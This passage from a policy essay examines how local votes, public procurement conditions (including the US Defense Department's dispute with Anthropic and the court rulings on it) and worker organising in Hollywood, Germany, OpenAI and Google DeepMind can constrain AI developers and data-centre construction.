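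The order had gaps. Two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the following weeks (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*), although the regulator said it was complying. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, predicted that he would lift the pause right after the election. She beat him on 3 November, and on 13 November his office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information. Permits had resumed by 16 November (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

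Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for Texans. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*, lists what she wants from companies:

- proof that households will not pay more for electricity or water
- skilled, licensed union labour
- no non-disclosure agreements
- water contracts that lapse if they threaten a community's supply

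She would also end subsidies and give residents a say in "if and how" data centres arrive.

Abbott could end his pause with a notice to the regulator even if politicians failed to agree, while Hinojosa's would continue until a law passed. Delay would therefore hurt developers and give their allies in the state Senate, which Republicans still control, a reason to negotiate. Hinojosa could also change her mind, since a governor's moratorium is a limit she would be setting on herself.

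The moratorium would not affect existing permits, and developers have about two months to obtain more before she takes office. She may also lack the authority to stop every project without a permit. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that no single state office decides whether a project goes ahead and that local officials may resist statewide limits.

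### How much construction opposition has stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the research company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition "blocked or delayed" between January and March. Data Center Watch had counted 48, worth $156 billion, in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 during the quarter.

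Adding blocked projects to delayed ones overstates the effect, because a company may still build a delayed project in full. Fortune reported more than 20 cancellations in the same quarter. If those are among Data Center Watch's 75 projects, only a little over a quarter of the total were cancelled. At the average value per project, those 20 would account for about $35 billion of the $130 billion. Readers of the free summary cannot calculate the exact figure, because Data Center Watch sells its data on individual projects.

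It is also hard to say what caused each delay. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, mentions regulation, ageing grids and limited electricity supply as other obstacles. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt site after protests and petitions, but blamed changes to the zoning rules. The protests may or may not have led to those changes.

Saline Township in Michigan shows that a local refusal can achieve little when the developer sues. In September 2025 the township board voted against rezoning farmland for a data centre. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The board settled within weeks, and construction of the $16 billion project went ahead. The developer could treat the lawsuit as a minor expense, but the small township faced years of legal fees and might have lost anyway.

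Companies that lose a site can also look for another. Fortune writes that, to a large cloud company, a blocked permit is "a routing problem". The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities and townships, so bans in 17 of them leave many alternatives, although far fewer have enough land and spare electricity for a large data centre. SpaceXAI has considered converting existing warehouses in Texas, and The Information's *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk’s Texas Data Center Ambitions* carries a headline about an Nvidia plan to put equipment in old telephone buildings. Reusing a building may require fewer permissions than constructing a new one.

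These examples show what companies are considering, but not how much of the lost capacity they recover. Measuring that would require tracking each refused project to see whether its owner built the same capacity elsewhere, and how much later. Data Center Watch's free summary gives no such figures.

The totals suggest that opposition had slowed the industry only slightly by the spring. In May the credit-rating company Moody's expected six large cloud companies to spend $785 billion on capital projects in 2026, and it thought chip shortages were constraining them more than local opposition was. Fortune put blocked projects at 8% to 20% of one year's spending. A higher estimate comes from comparing the full value of blocked or delayed projects, many of them only delayed, with a single year's spending. If the first quarter's $130 billion were repeated all year, the total would be $520 billion,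 or two-thirds of the 2026 spending figure.

Opposition could matter much more if whole states restricted data centres. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to do so hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Companies cannot move that much construction as easily as one building. So far, statewide efforts have mostly failed. A proposed ban in Ohio on data centres above 25 megawatts missed its deadline for signatures, and a statewide ban in Maine failed by one vote in the House. The federal government could also override local bans.

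### What the limits mean for compute

A single vote can involve a lot of compute. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, Meta's site in Piqua could power about a million of them. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI laboratory was using roughly that much compute in December 2025. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so the site's computing capacity could be higher.

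A town with the popular 25-megawatt limit could still host the training of a frontier model. A site of that size could power almost 18,000 H100s, which at 40% of their maximum speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 160 days, although few developers would choose to wait that long. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train.

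Voters were mostly trying to protect themselves from the local effects of data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists their worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local grids. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), a Florida organiser says people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Some voters probably also disliked AI itself. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate for Congress, but the question did not separate the two.

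None of the kinds of measure Ballotpedia counts sets terms for training or using a model. Refusing a data centre gives a town no say over what the company does in the next one, and towns that accept one have usually bargained only over the building. If the company solves the problems with water and bills, much of the opposition may disappear without the company changing its plans for AI.

### Turning a veto into conditions

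A community gains more from the power to refuse a data centre if it can trade its approval for benefits. The most a developer will pay is the extra cost of building elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving to another site would cost $200 million in delays and new equipment. The town could ask for nearly that much in benefits. If a neighbouring town would accept the project for $20 million and moving there would cost $30 million, the limit would fall to $50 million. Towns that bargain separately can therefore undercut one another, and a statewide law such as Hinojosa's would prevent this within the state.

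Saline's settlement was a bargain of this kind, although the township made it under threat. The developer accepted limits on noise and water use and promised about $14 million, less than 0.1% of the project's value, for fire services, farmland protection and community projects.

Several of November's measures strengthen residents' negotiating position. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and has set enforceable standards for its effects on the community. Perry's voters will require developers of very large data centres to provide financial guarantees before receiving certain tax breaks. In Ashville, by contrast, voters rejected the terms that were guiding the village's negotiations with a data centre company, a risk councils take when they negotiate without their residents.

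Residents can also bargain directly through a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises local benefits and community groups agree to support or stop opposing its project. In Los Angeles in 2001, a coalition of about thirty groups won promises on local hiring, wages, housing and parks from the developer of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center. The groups were organised and could withhold their support from a developer that needed public approvals and wanted to avoid a long fight.

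Deliberation could help a community decide what to ask for. A ballot offers only yes or no, but an assembly could compare lower bills with limits on noise, or decide that no offer would be enough. Belgium's agency for radioactive waste used a similar approach after many towns had refused to host a repository. From 1999 it paid for partnerships in which residents of Dessel and neighbouring Mol worked with engineers on the design and local conditions. Each council could still refuse, but both eventually accepted on conditions that included a local fund and a continuing role for residents. The government chose Dessel in 2006.

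Deliberation can end in refusal. In 2016 about two-thirds of a citizens' jury of some 350 people in South Australia rejected a plan to import nuclear waste, whatever the terms. A company that paid for a similar process over a data centre would have to accept that residents might reject it. If they could discuss only the conditions, they would be in the same position as the people AI developers consult about chatbots.

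A town would find it much harder to demand conditions on AI itself. American courts require a connection between the harm a building would do and any land or money a government demands in return for a permit. Zoning law concerns the use of land, so a city that withheld a permit until somebody postponed a training run would probably lose in court. A private benefits agreement could go further, but the company that signs it may not control the models. In Trenton, residents face Prologis, a landlord that may rent the building to Amazon. Amazon may then rent the chips to an AI developer that has never dealt with the town.

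## Public procurement as a source of conditions

A public body has more say over AI itself when it is the customer. A city buying a chatbot can state how the chatbot must behave, check that it does, and stop paying if it doesn't. The city usually needs no new law to do this, because governments already choose what they buy.

### How a purchase condition works

A purchase condition has four parts. In this invented example, a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit.

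| Part | What the city writes | Where citizens could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The chatbot must answer 95% of test questions correctly in each of five languages | An assembly sets the requirements, or decides that the city should not buy a chatbot |
| Contract clause | The supplier must keep to that standard and give 30 days' notice before changing the model | A panel lists the terms that officials may not trade away in negotiations |
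| Audit right | An outside tester may repeat the test every three months | The panel chooses some of the questions and publishes the results |
| Remedy | The city pays less after one failed test and may terminate after two | The panel can force a public hearing on termination |

A procurement condition binds a supplier only if the city can detect a breach through an audit and has a remedy when it finds one. Citizens have the most influence while the city is writing the specification, because bidders can still include the cost of a requirement in their price. After the city signs, adding a requirement means renegotiating with a supplier that knows the city already depends on it.

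Nothing obliges officials to involve the people affected, as Allegheny County's child-welfare tool showed. A council could pass an ordinance requiring every tender to include a panel's terms unless officials gave reasons for removing them. This arrangement would be L2 on the Democracy Levels scale.

The law also restricts what a public buyer can ask for. In the European Union, contract conditions must relate to what the authority is buying. A city could set standards for its own chatbot but could not favour a bidder for agreeing to postpone an unrelated training run. American states have more freedom, but they cannot use their purchases to regulate in areas reserved for federal law. Wisconsin had a rule against buying from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in 1986 because the state was punishing the companies'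 conduct, not just choosing a supplier.

### Tang's four tests

The four safeguards that Tang recommended in the September interview are useful tests of whether a buyer could carry out a threat to terminate.

A city may depend on a single model developer without realizing it, because two software companies can build their products on the same model. For the housing chatbot, a readable audit trail would record questions, answers and model versions. A contractual right to leave is of little use if the supplier keeps the city's data in a form that nobody else can use.

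The city might rehearse its fallback by switching the chatbot off for a day to see whether its telephone staff can cope. Tang compares this "downgrade drill" to a fire drill and suggests a harder version, "airplane mode", in which an institution disconnects from the network to see whether its AI still works. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can already run a capable model. Such a model might be good enough to answer questions about benefits, though not to replace a frontier model in demanding work.

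Passing all four tests strengthens the buyer, whatever its aims. A health service that is free to leave its supplier could use that freedom to demand better safety testing, but another agency could use it to demand that a supplier remove its safeguards.

### What a contract is worth to a developer

In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement of the same size. The Odyssean Institute contrasts OpenAI's contract with the company's Democratic Inputs programme, in which the public's role was purely advisory. OpenAI put $1 million into the programme's grants, so the defence contract was worth up to 200 times as much.

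Even so, the contract was small next to a leading developer's sales. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, which was 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15% of its $17 billion a year later. At the later rate, the company takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. Mowshowitz notes that it also had $131 billion on hand when it filed its share-offering documents.

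A buyer cannot expect a supplier to give up more than the contract is worth to it. Even if the entire $200 million contract were profit, it would cover only a tenth of the $2 billion that a three-month delay cost the developer in the earlier invented example. A single contract can therefore pay for documentation, testing and a special version of a model, but it can't pay a developer to hold back training.

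Some buyers matter beyond their share of sales, partly because of the certifications they require. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 it won the highest levels of federal cloud security approval for unclassified work. Approvals like these make it easier to sell to other agencies and reassure private customers. That August the company agreed to supply all three branches of the federal government for a nominal $1, which makes sense only if it expected to gain something other than the fee.

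Contractors also pass a government's conditions on to their own suppliers. The design-software company Figma built features for federal customers on Claude. In May 2026 it warned investors that it might lose government sales if the Defense Department's action against Anthropic stood, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

Buyers can also act as a group, but they would have to be willing to leave the supplier together. A group would have to spend $3.4 billion a year to account for 5% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, which would take 340 agencies spending $10 million each.

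The best precedent for a purchasing rule that changed a whole industry is probably Energy Star, a label for electronics that save power. In 1993 President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers that met the standard, and within a few years most new personal computers did. Meeting the standard cost manufacturers little, and making one version for everybody was cheaper than making two. AI developers have less reason to extend a government's terms to everyone else, because they can easily offer different versions and usage policies to different customers. Anthropic has already done this for national security agencies.

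### Cities and regions

Most local governments are too small to negotiate with a frontier developer, so some of them share standard terms. San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and several hundred public agencies have joined. Its members share a factsheet on which suppliers describe a system's training data, test results and known weaknesses, and a template agreement that adds contractual duties. A small town can use both without hiring a specialist lawyer. But each agency still signs its own contracts, so the coalition doesn't give its members the bargaining power of a single large customer.

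Amsterdam published standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems in 2020. They distinguish three kinds of openness:

- The supplier explains the purpose of the system and the main choices behind its design.
- The supplier gives the city what it needs to explain a decision to the person affected.
- The supplier lets auditors inspect technical details, such as code and data, in confidence.

The third arrangement addresses suppliers' usual objection that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but it also requires residents to trust the auditor. Experts working with the European Commission drew on the clauses to write a set of voluntary model terms, first published in 2023, that any public buyer in the European Union can use.

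There is less evidence about what suppliers have accepted than there is that governments like the templates. San José publishes descriptions of AI systems it uses, including a Google translation tool, so at least some suppliers will answer questions about their products. But answering questions is a small concession, and it does not show that a frontier developer would let a city audit its model or accept a penalty for changing it.

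Cities often buy AI through an intermediary, such as a cloud company or a software firm. The intermediary can promise the city an audit but cannot deliver one unless its contract with the developer allows it. Conditions set by cities therefore work better on specialised products, whose makers depend on public customers, than on general-purpose models.

Transparency does not give residents the power to decide either. Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model that looked for possible errors in welfare applications. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed it, but the city went ahead with a trial in 2023 and dropped the model only after the trial showed it was still biased. The city built Smart Check itself, so the case did not involve the purchasing clauses, but a better contract would not have given the council a veto.

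### Federal rules on model outputs

The US government has gone further than any city by making the content of a model's answers a condition of purchase. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers.

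The order has the same four parts as the housing contract. The two principles are the specification, and agencies must write them into contracts. In guidance from December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to collect documents such as usage policies and summaries of a model's training and limits, and to give users a way to report answers that break the rules. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier failed to comply and did not fix the problem in time, the supplier must pay for removing the system.

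A supplier can satisfy much of the order through disclosure or a version made for the government, so the order need not change what other customers receive. Compliance is also hard to audit. Testers can measure whether a model gets dates right, but people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on immigration or abortion. A representative panel would be well placed to judge that, but the order does not provide for one. Frazier's proposed council of 100 citizens would choose federal AI standards through the same kind of contract.

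### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The Defense Department has used Claude since 2024. Its agreement with Anthropic let it do more than ordinary customers could, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Here the supplier imposed conditions on the buyer. Those conditions would have failed Tang's test of a readable audit trail, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

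The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

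Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also raised the possibility of using emergency powers to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

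The government did far more than end a contract. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude. A formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified it, emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

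This gave the buyer much more leverage than the contract alone would have. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's $200 million. More than 100 business customers asked about the consequences of working with the company. Anthropic still refused to drop the two limits, so it apparently considered dropping them worse than the threatened loss. A supplier that depended on federal contracts could hardly have refused.

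Anthropic's actual loss is hard to establish, because a judge blocked most of the measures after 27 days and the company's sales kept growing. Government agencies also still wanted its products, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying its Mythos model.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

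| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department by 2–1 |
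| Main finding | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department had good grounds to treat Claude as a security risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had also denied Anthropic a fair process and exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in military use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are opaque. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but in her view it had stopped acting as a customer and used the state's power to punish a critic.

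The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the department from the start. According to MeriTalk, when the court declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". But Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas pressed Anthropic on how quickly models change. A department that has tested today's model knows little about the one it will need in three months. Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Henderson dissented.

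The department's case has some force. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could phone the company to ask for an exception to one of its limits, and no commander would want to rely on that. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good argument for refusing to buy from Anthropic, but a much weaker one for forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for payroll.

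Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

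For now, the two rulings appear to keep Claude out of defence systems while leaving other agencies free to buy it. Contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

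### Whose conditions

Hegseth justified his position in democratic terms, writing that the president and "the American people alone" would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Unlike Amodei, the president was elected. But Hegseth issued the "any lawful use" rule in a memorandum, and the public had no more part in writing it than in writing Anthropic's two limits.

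The department would presumably have objected just as strongly if a citizens' assembly had written the same two limits. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it, and a supplier carrying out an assembly's decision would also hold a veto. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so a limit that one supplier adopts, for whatever reason, lasts only until the buyer finds another supplier willing to do the work.

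The department came close to passing Tang's tests. It had other suppliers, could test each model before using it, and was free to leave. It fell short on the fallback, because it allowed itself up to six months to remove Claude. A city housing office is unlikely to be as well prepared. But the department used its strong position to demand fewer restrictions on AI, which shows that good procurement practice cannot by itself make AI accountable to the public.

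The public could take part in procurement through the rules that bind the official who signs the contract. Federal law normally requires agencies to invite comments on purchasing rules that significantly affect outsiders, but these comments are only advisory. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, invited comments on a proposed standard clause that would allow agencies to use AI for any lawful government purpose.

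Legislation would be firmer than conditions in individual contracts. A contract for "any lawful use" leaves the law as the only limit on the buyer. If Congress prohibited the two uses that Anthropic objected to, the prohibition would apply to the department under every such contract, including those with suppliers that had never asked for such a limit.

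## Collective bargaining and the withdrawal of labour

A compute holder also depends on its workers, who can demand limits without waiting for a legislature or a large customer to act. Their leverage comes from being able to withhold their cooperation together. A rich company can usually replace one engineer who resigns, but a thousand who stop work on the same day could set it back by months. They therefore raise R in the inequality C < pS + R far more than they would by leaving one at a time.

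In collective bargaining, a union uses the threat to withdraw labour to negotiate a contract for a whole group of workers. In the United States the contract usually prohibits strikes while it is in force, and in return the union can take the employer to arbitration for breaking it.

### The Scandinavian design projects

Scandinavian unions began bargaining over computers in the 1970s. Norway's Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to study the planning and control systems that employers were bringing into factories, so that its members could negotiate over them. Local agreements followed, and in 1975 Norway's main union federation and employers' association signed a national agreement that required management to explain planned systems early, in language that non-specialists could follow. Sweden then passed a law that required employers to negotiate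 before making major changes, although the employer still had the final decision when talks failed.

UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1985, went further by letting workers help design the technology. Typesetters feared that computers would destroy their craft. Before the equipment existed, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark used cardboard mock-ups to work out what a good computer system for laying out newspaper pages would need.

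The typesetters' opinions counted because their union could negotiate over the equipment. Pandey and Saxena argue that North American researchers later turned this political project into a design method, and so lost the independent power behind it. A company today may run similar design exercises with people who have no union.

UTOPIA had limited success even with a union involved. The system it helped design never sold widely, and desktop publishing soon let journalists and editors lay out pages themselves. The union could influence how a newspaper used computers, but not what the computer industry developed next.

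AI divides workers in the same way. Scriptwriters and clerks can bargain over how their employers use models, but only the people who build models, or the hardware that runs them, can withhold labour that AI development needs.

### Writers and performers

American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99% of voting members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) approved the contract that followed. Performers, who also struck that year, have since won further terms through their union, SAG-AFTRA.

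| Contract | What the employer may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Pay only a rewrite fee for work on an unpublished AI draft, or make a writer use ChatGPT to write | Generate drafts, and refuse to let writers use AI |
| Performers in commercials, 2025 | Use a digital replica of a performer without paying as if the person had performed | Use the replica and pay |
| Writers, 2026 | License scripts to train a commercial AI system without notifying the guild | Grant the licence |
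| Film and television performers, 2026 | Give a human role to a synthetic performer that adds no "significant additional value" | Use one that passes this test |

The 2023 writers' contract works mainly by removing the money a studio would save by using AI drafts. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the contract's example of a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. The studio must disclose that AI produced the draft and pay the writer at least the minimum for a new screenplay, plus the extra amount due when a writer starts without assigned material. A second writer later hired to revise the result gets the ordinary rewrite rate.

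The guild's contract says only that AI output does not count as literary material. It does not expressly stop a studio from filming an AI script without hiring a writer, although the guild's own summary, that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", sounds like a ban. Studios have so far had other reasons to hire writers, including doubts about whether anybody can own the copyright in AI-generated text.

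The guild can take breaches to arbitration and has a right to meet each studio twice a year about the studio's use of AI. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, it has met every major studio. These meetings matter because a writer may not be able to tell where a draft came from.

The 2026 contract added much less. According to WGA's summary, studios that license scripts for AI training must notify the guild and, if asked, discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. This is close to a response duty. The union's main aim was to rescue its health fund, and it won a projected $321 million or more in extra contributions. WGA (2026) announced that 90.38% of voters approved the deal, which runs until May 2030. Writers have probably given up their best chance to strike over AI until then, and the technology could change a great deal in those four years.

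Performers' contracts also use fees to deter producers from using synthetic performers, meaning those that AI has created from nothing. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), when a synthetic performer appears in a commercial beside a human lead, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees and contribute to the union's benefit plans. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes a memorandum for the 2026 film and television contract in which producers say they do not intend to use synthetic performers in human roles unless the film would gain "significant additional value".

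Nobody has defined that phrase. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* adds that a producer must show an advantage over both a human performer and a digital replica of one. RedShark News reports that union leaders expect the test and an arbitration clause to confine synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. They may be right, but the test would restrict producers very little if an arbitrator accepted lower costs as "value".

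Hollywood's unions negotiate with the major studios through a single association, so a studio that accepts a costly rule knows that its main competitors have accepted it too, which lowers C in the inequality. AI developers' staff lack this advantage. But the Hollywood contracts cover film-making, not AI development. They bind Amazon as a film studio but don't limit what customers train on its chips.

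### German works councils

German workers can block some uses of AI without striking. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, which represents both union members and non-members. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. This covers much workplace AI, because the software normally records what its users do.

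If a council and the employer disagree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. A council can also ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead without agreement. Since 2021 the law has made it easier for councils to bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. Councils may not call strikes, so their only powers are those the law gives them.

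In a January 2024 case, a works council in Hamburg tried to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The labour court ruled against the council because the employer could not see the accounts' data and so could not use it to monitor anyone. The council's strongest right concerned surveillance by the employer and did not allow it to object to the model itself.

Board seats would give workers a say in more decisions than collective bargaining does. One Project cites Germany's requirement for worker representation on company boards as a precedent for public ownership of AI. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. Workers' representatives on a similar board at a frontier developer could discuss the next training run, but they could not stop it if the shareholders' representatives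 voted together, because the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties.

### The threat to leave OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how quickly the people who build AI could overrule those formally in charge. On 17 November, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

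The OpenAI employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered to hire everyone who left and had the compute they needed to continue their work. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They were able to act without a union because nearly all of them shared a single demand.

The OpenAI staff's threat to quit is the strongest evidence that a frontier developer depends on its researchers' cooperation, but it is poor evidence that researchers will use their power to restrain development. OpenAI had given its non-profit board control so that the mission could come before profit, and the threat forced out most of that board. A walkout meant to slow AI down would also speed up a competitor if the researchers went to work there.

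### Organising at Google DeepMind

Google's staff have tried to restrict what their employer does with AI. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Google also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but only Google could enforce that pledge. Its parent company dropped the pledge in February 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

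Employees of Google DeepMind in Britain now want a union contract. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Google refused but offered talks through the state conciliation service. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* lists the employees' demands, which include an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, and the return of the old pledge.

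It is unclear how many of their colleagues agree. Computer Weekly reported that 98% backed the move in a vote of CWU members, but DeepMind's employees in general had not voted, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200.

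The unions need a majority of those who vote. If half of 1,200 people took part, 301 votes would be enough. But winning would not give them a right to negotiate over military contracts. According to the British government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, a recognised union can require the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management makes this argument. The tribunal can impose a legally enforceable procedure for the talks, but the employer does not have to agree to anything.

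The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that a company does not have to bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, though it must bargain over the effects on staff. An AI company would probably not have to bargain over which model to train either.

A voluntary agreement can cover anything the two sides choose. DeepMind's organisers want staff to have the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology for automated killing or indiscriminate surveillance. Such a right is easier to present as a condition of employment than a demand to cancel a contract is, but it would be weaker, because Google could give the work to somebody who didn't object. It would constrain the company only if enough people with scarce skills used it.

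The organisers could also strike. JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reported that they were discussing "research strikes", in which staff would temporarily stop work on products such as Gemini. British unions can call a strike even if the employer doesn't recognise them, but the law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms, working conditions and duties. A strike over foreign policy might therefore expose the unions to a lawsuit.

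So far the campaign has secured neither recognition nor the end of a military contract. Its clearest effect followed a resignation. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left over the company's military work. Liguori published an employment agreement that barred staff for life from criticising DeepMind, and Steinhorn writes that the company is looking to amend such clauses retroactively. Google would give up little by doing so, but the change would make the next protest easier.

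A failed application could delay the unions for a long time, because once the tribunal accepts one, it cannot accept another from the same union for substantially the same group of workers for three years. Organising has become a little easier, however. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google is letting a third union, Prospect, recruit on its premises after a new law gave unions a right of access.

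### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 employees of several frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total has since reached 1,171.

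The letter's signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Managers and staff were lobbying a government together, which is very different from a union bargaining with an employer. The signatories neither asked any employer to slow down nor threatened to stop work.

They approached the government because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. But the letter secured no binding commitment. Amodei's legislative plan followed in November, but he had signed the letter himself, so the plan is hard to count as a concession to his staff. By early December, Congress had passed no law to provide the tools.

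The same people could make a much stronger demand. Researchers at every leading American developer could refuse to work on AI that improves itself until their employers accepted a common waiting period. No American company would lose ground to another by agreeing, much as no Hollywood studio loses ground to another under the writers' contract. Foreign developers could still catch up, and the companies might need an exemption from competition law. The researchers would also need an organisation that could sustain the refusal for months while their employers offered large sums to anyone who returned.

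Many would have strong reasons to accept. AI developers pay much of their researchers' wages in shares, so a strike that hurt the company would also hurt the strikers. Steinhorn attributes the weakness of unions in technology partly to high pay and stock options, and cites official figures that 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical occupations belong to a union. Job security may be a better recruiting issue. In July, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*, a petition at Google alone drew almost four times as many signatures as the pacing letter did across the industry, though Google is far larger than any AI laboratory.

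### Creators and data suppliers

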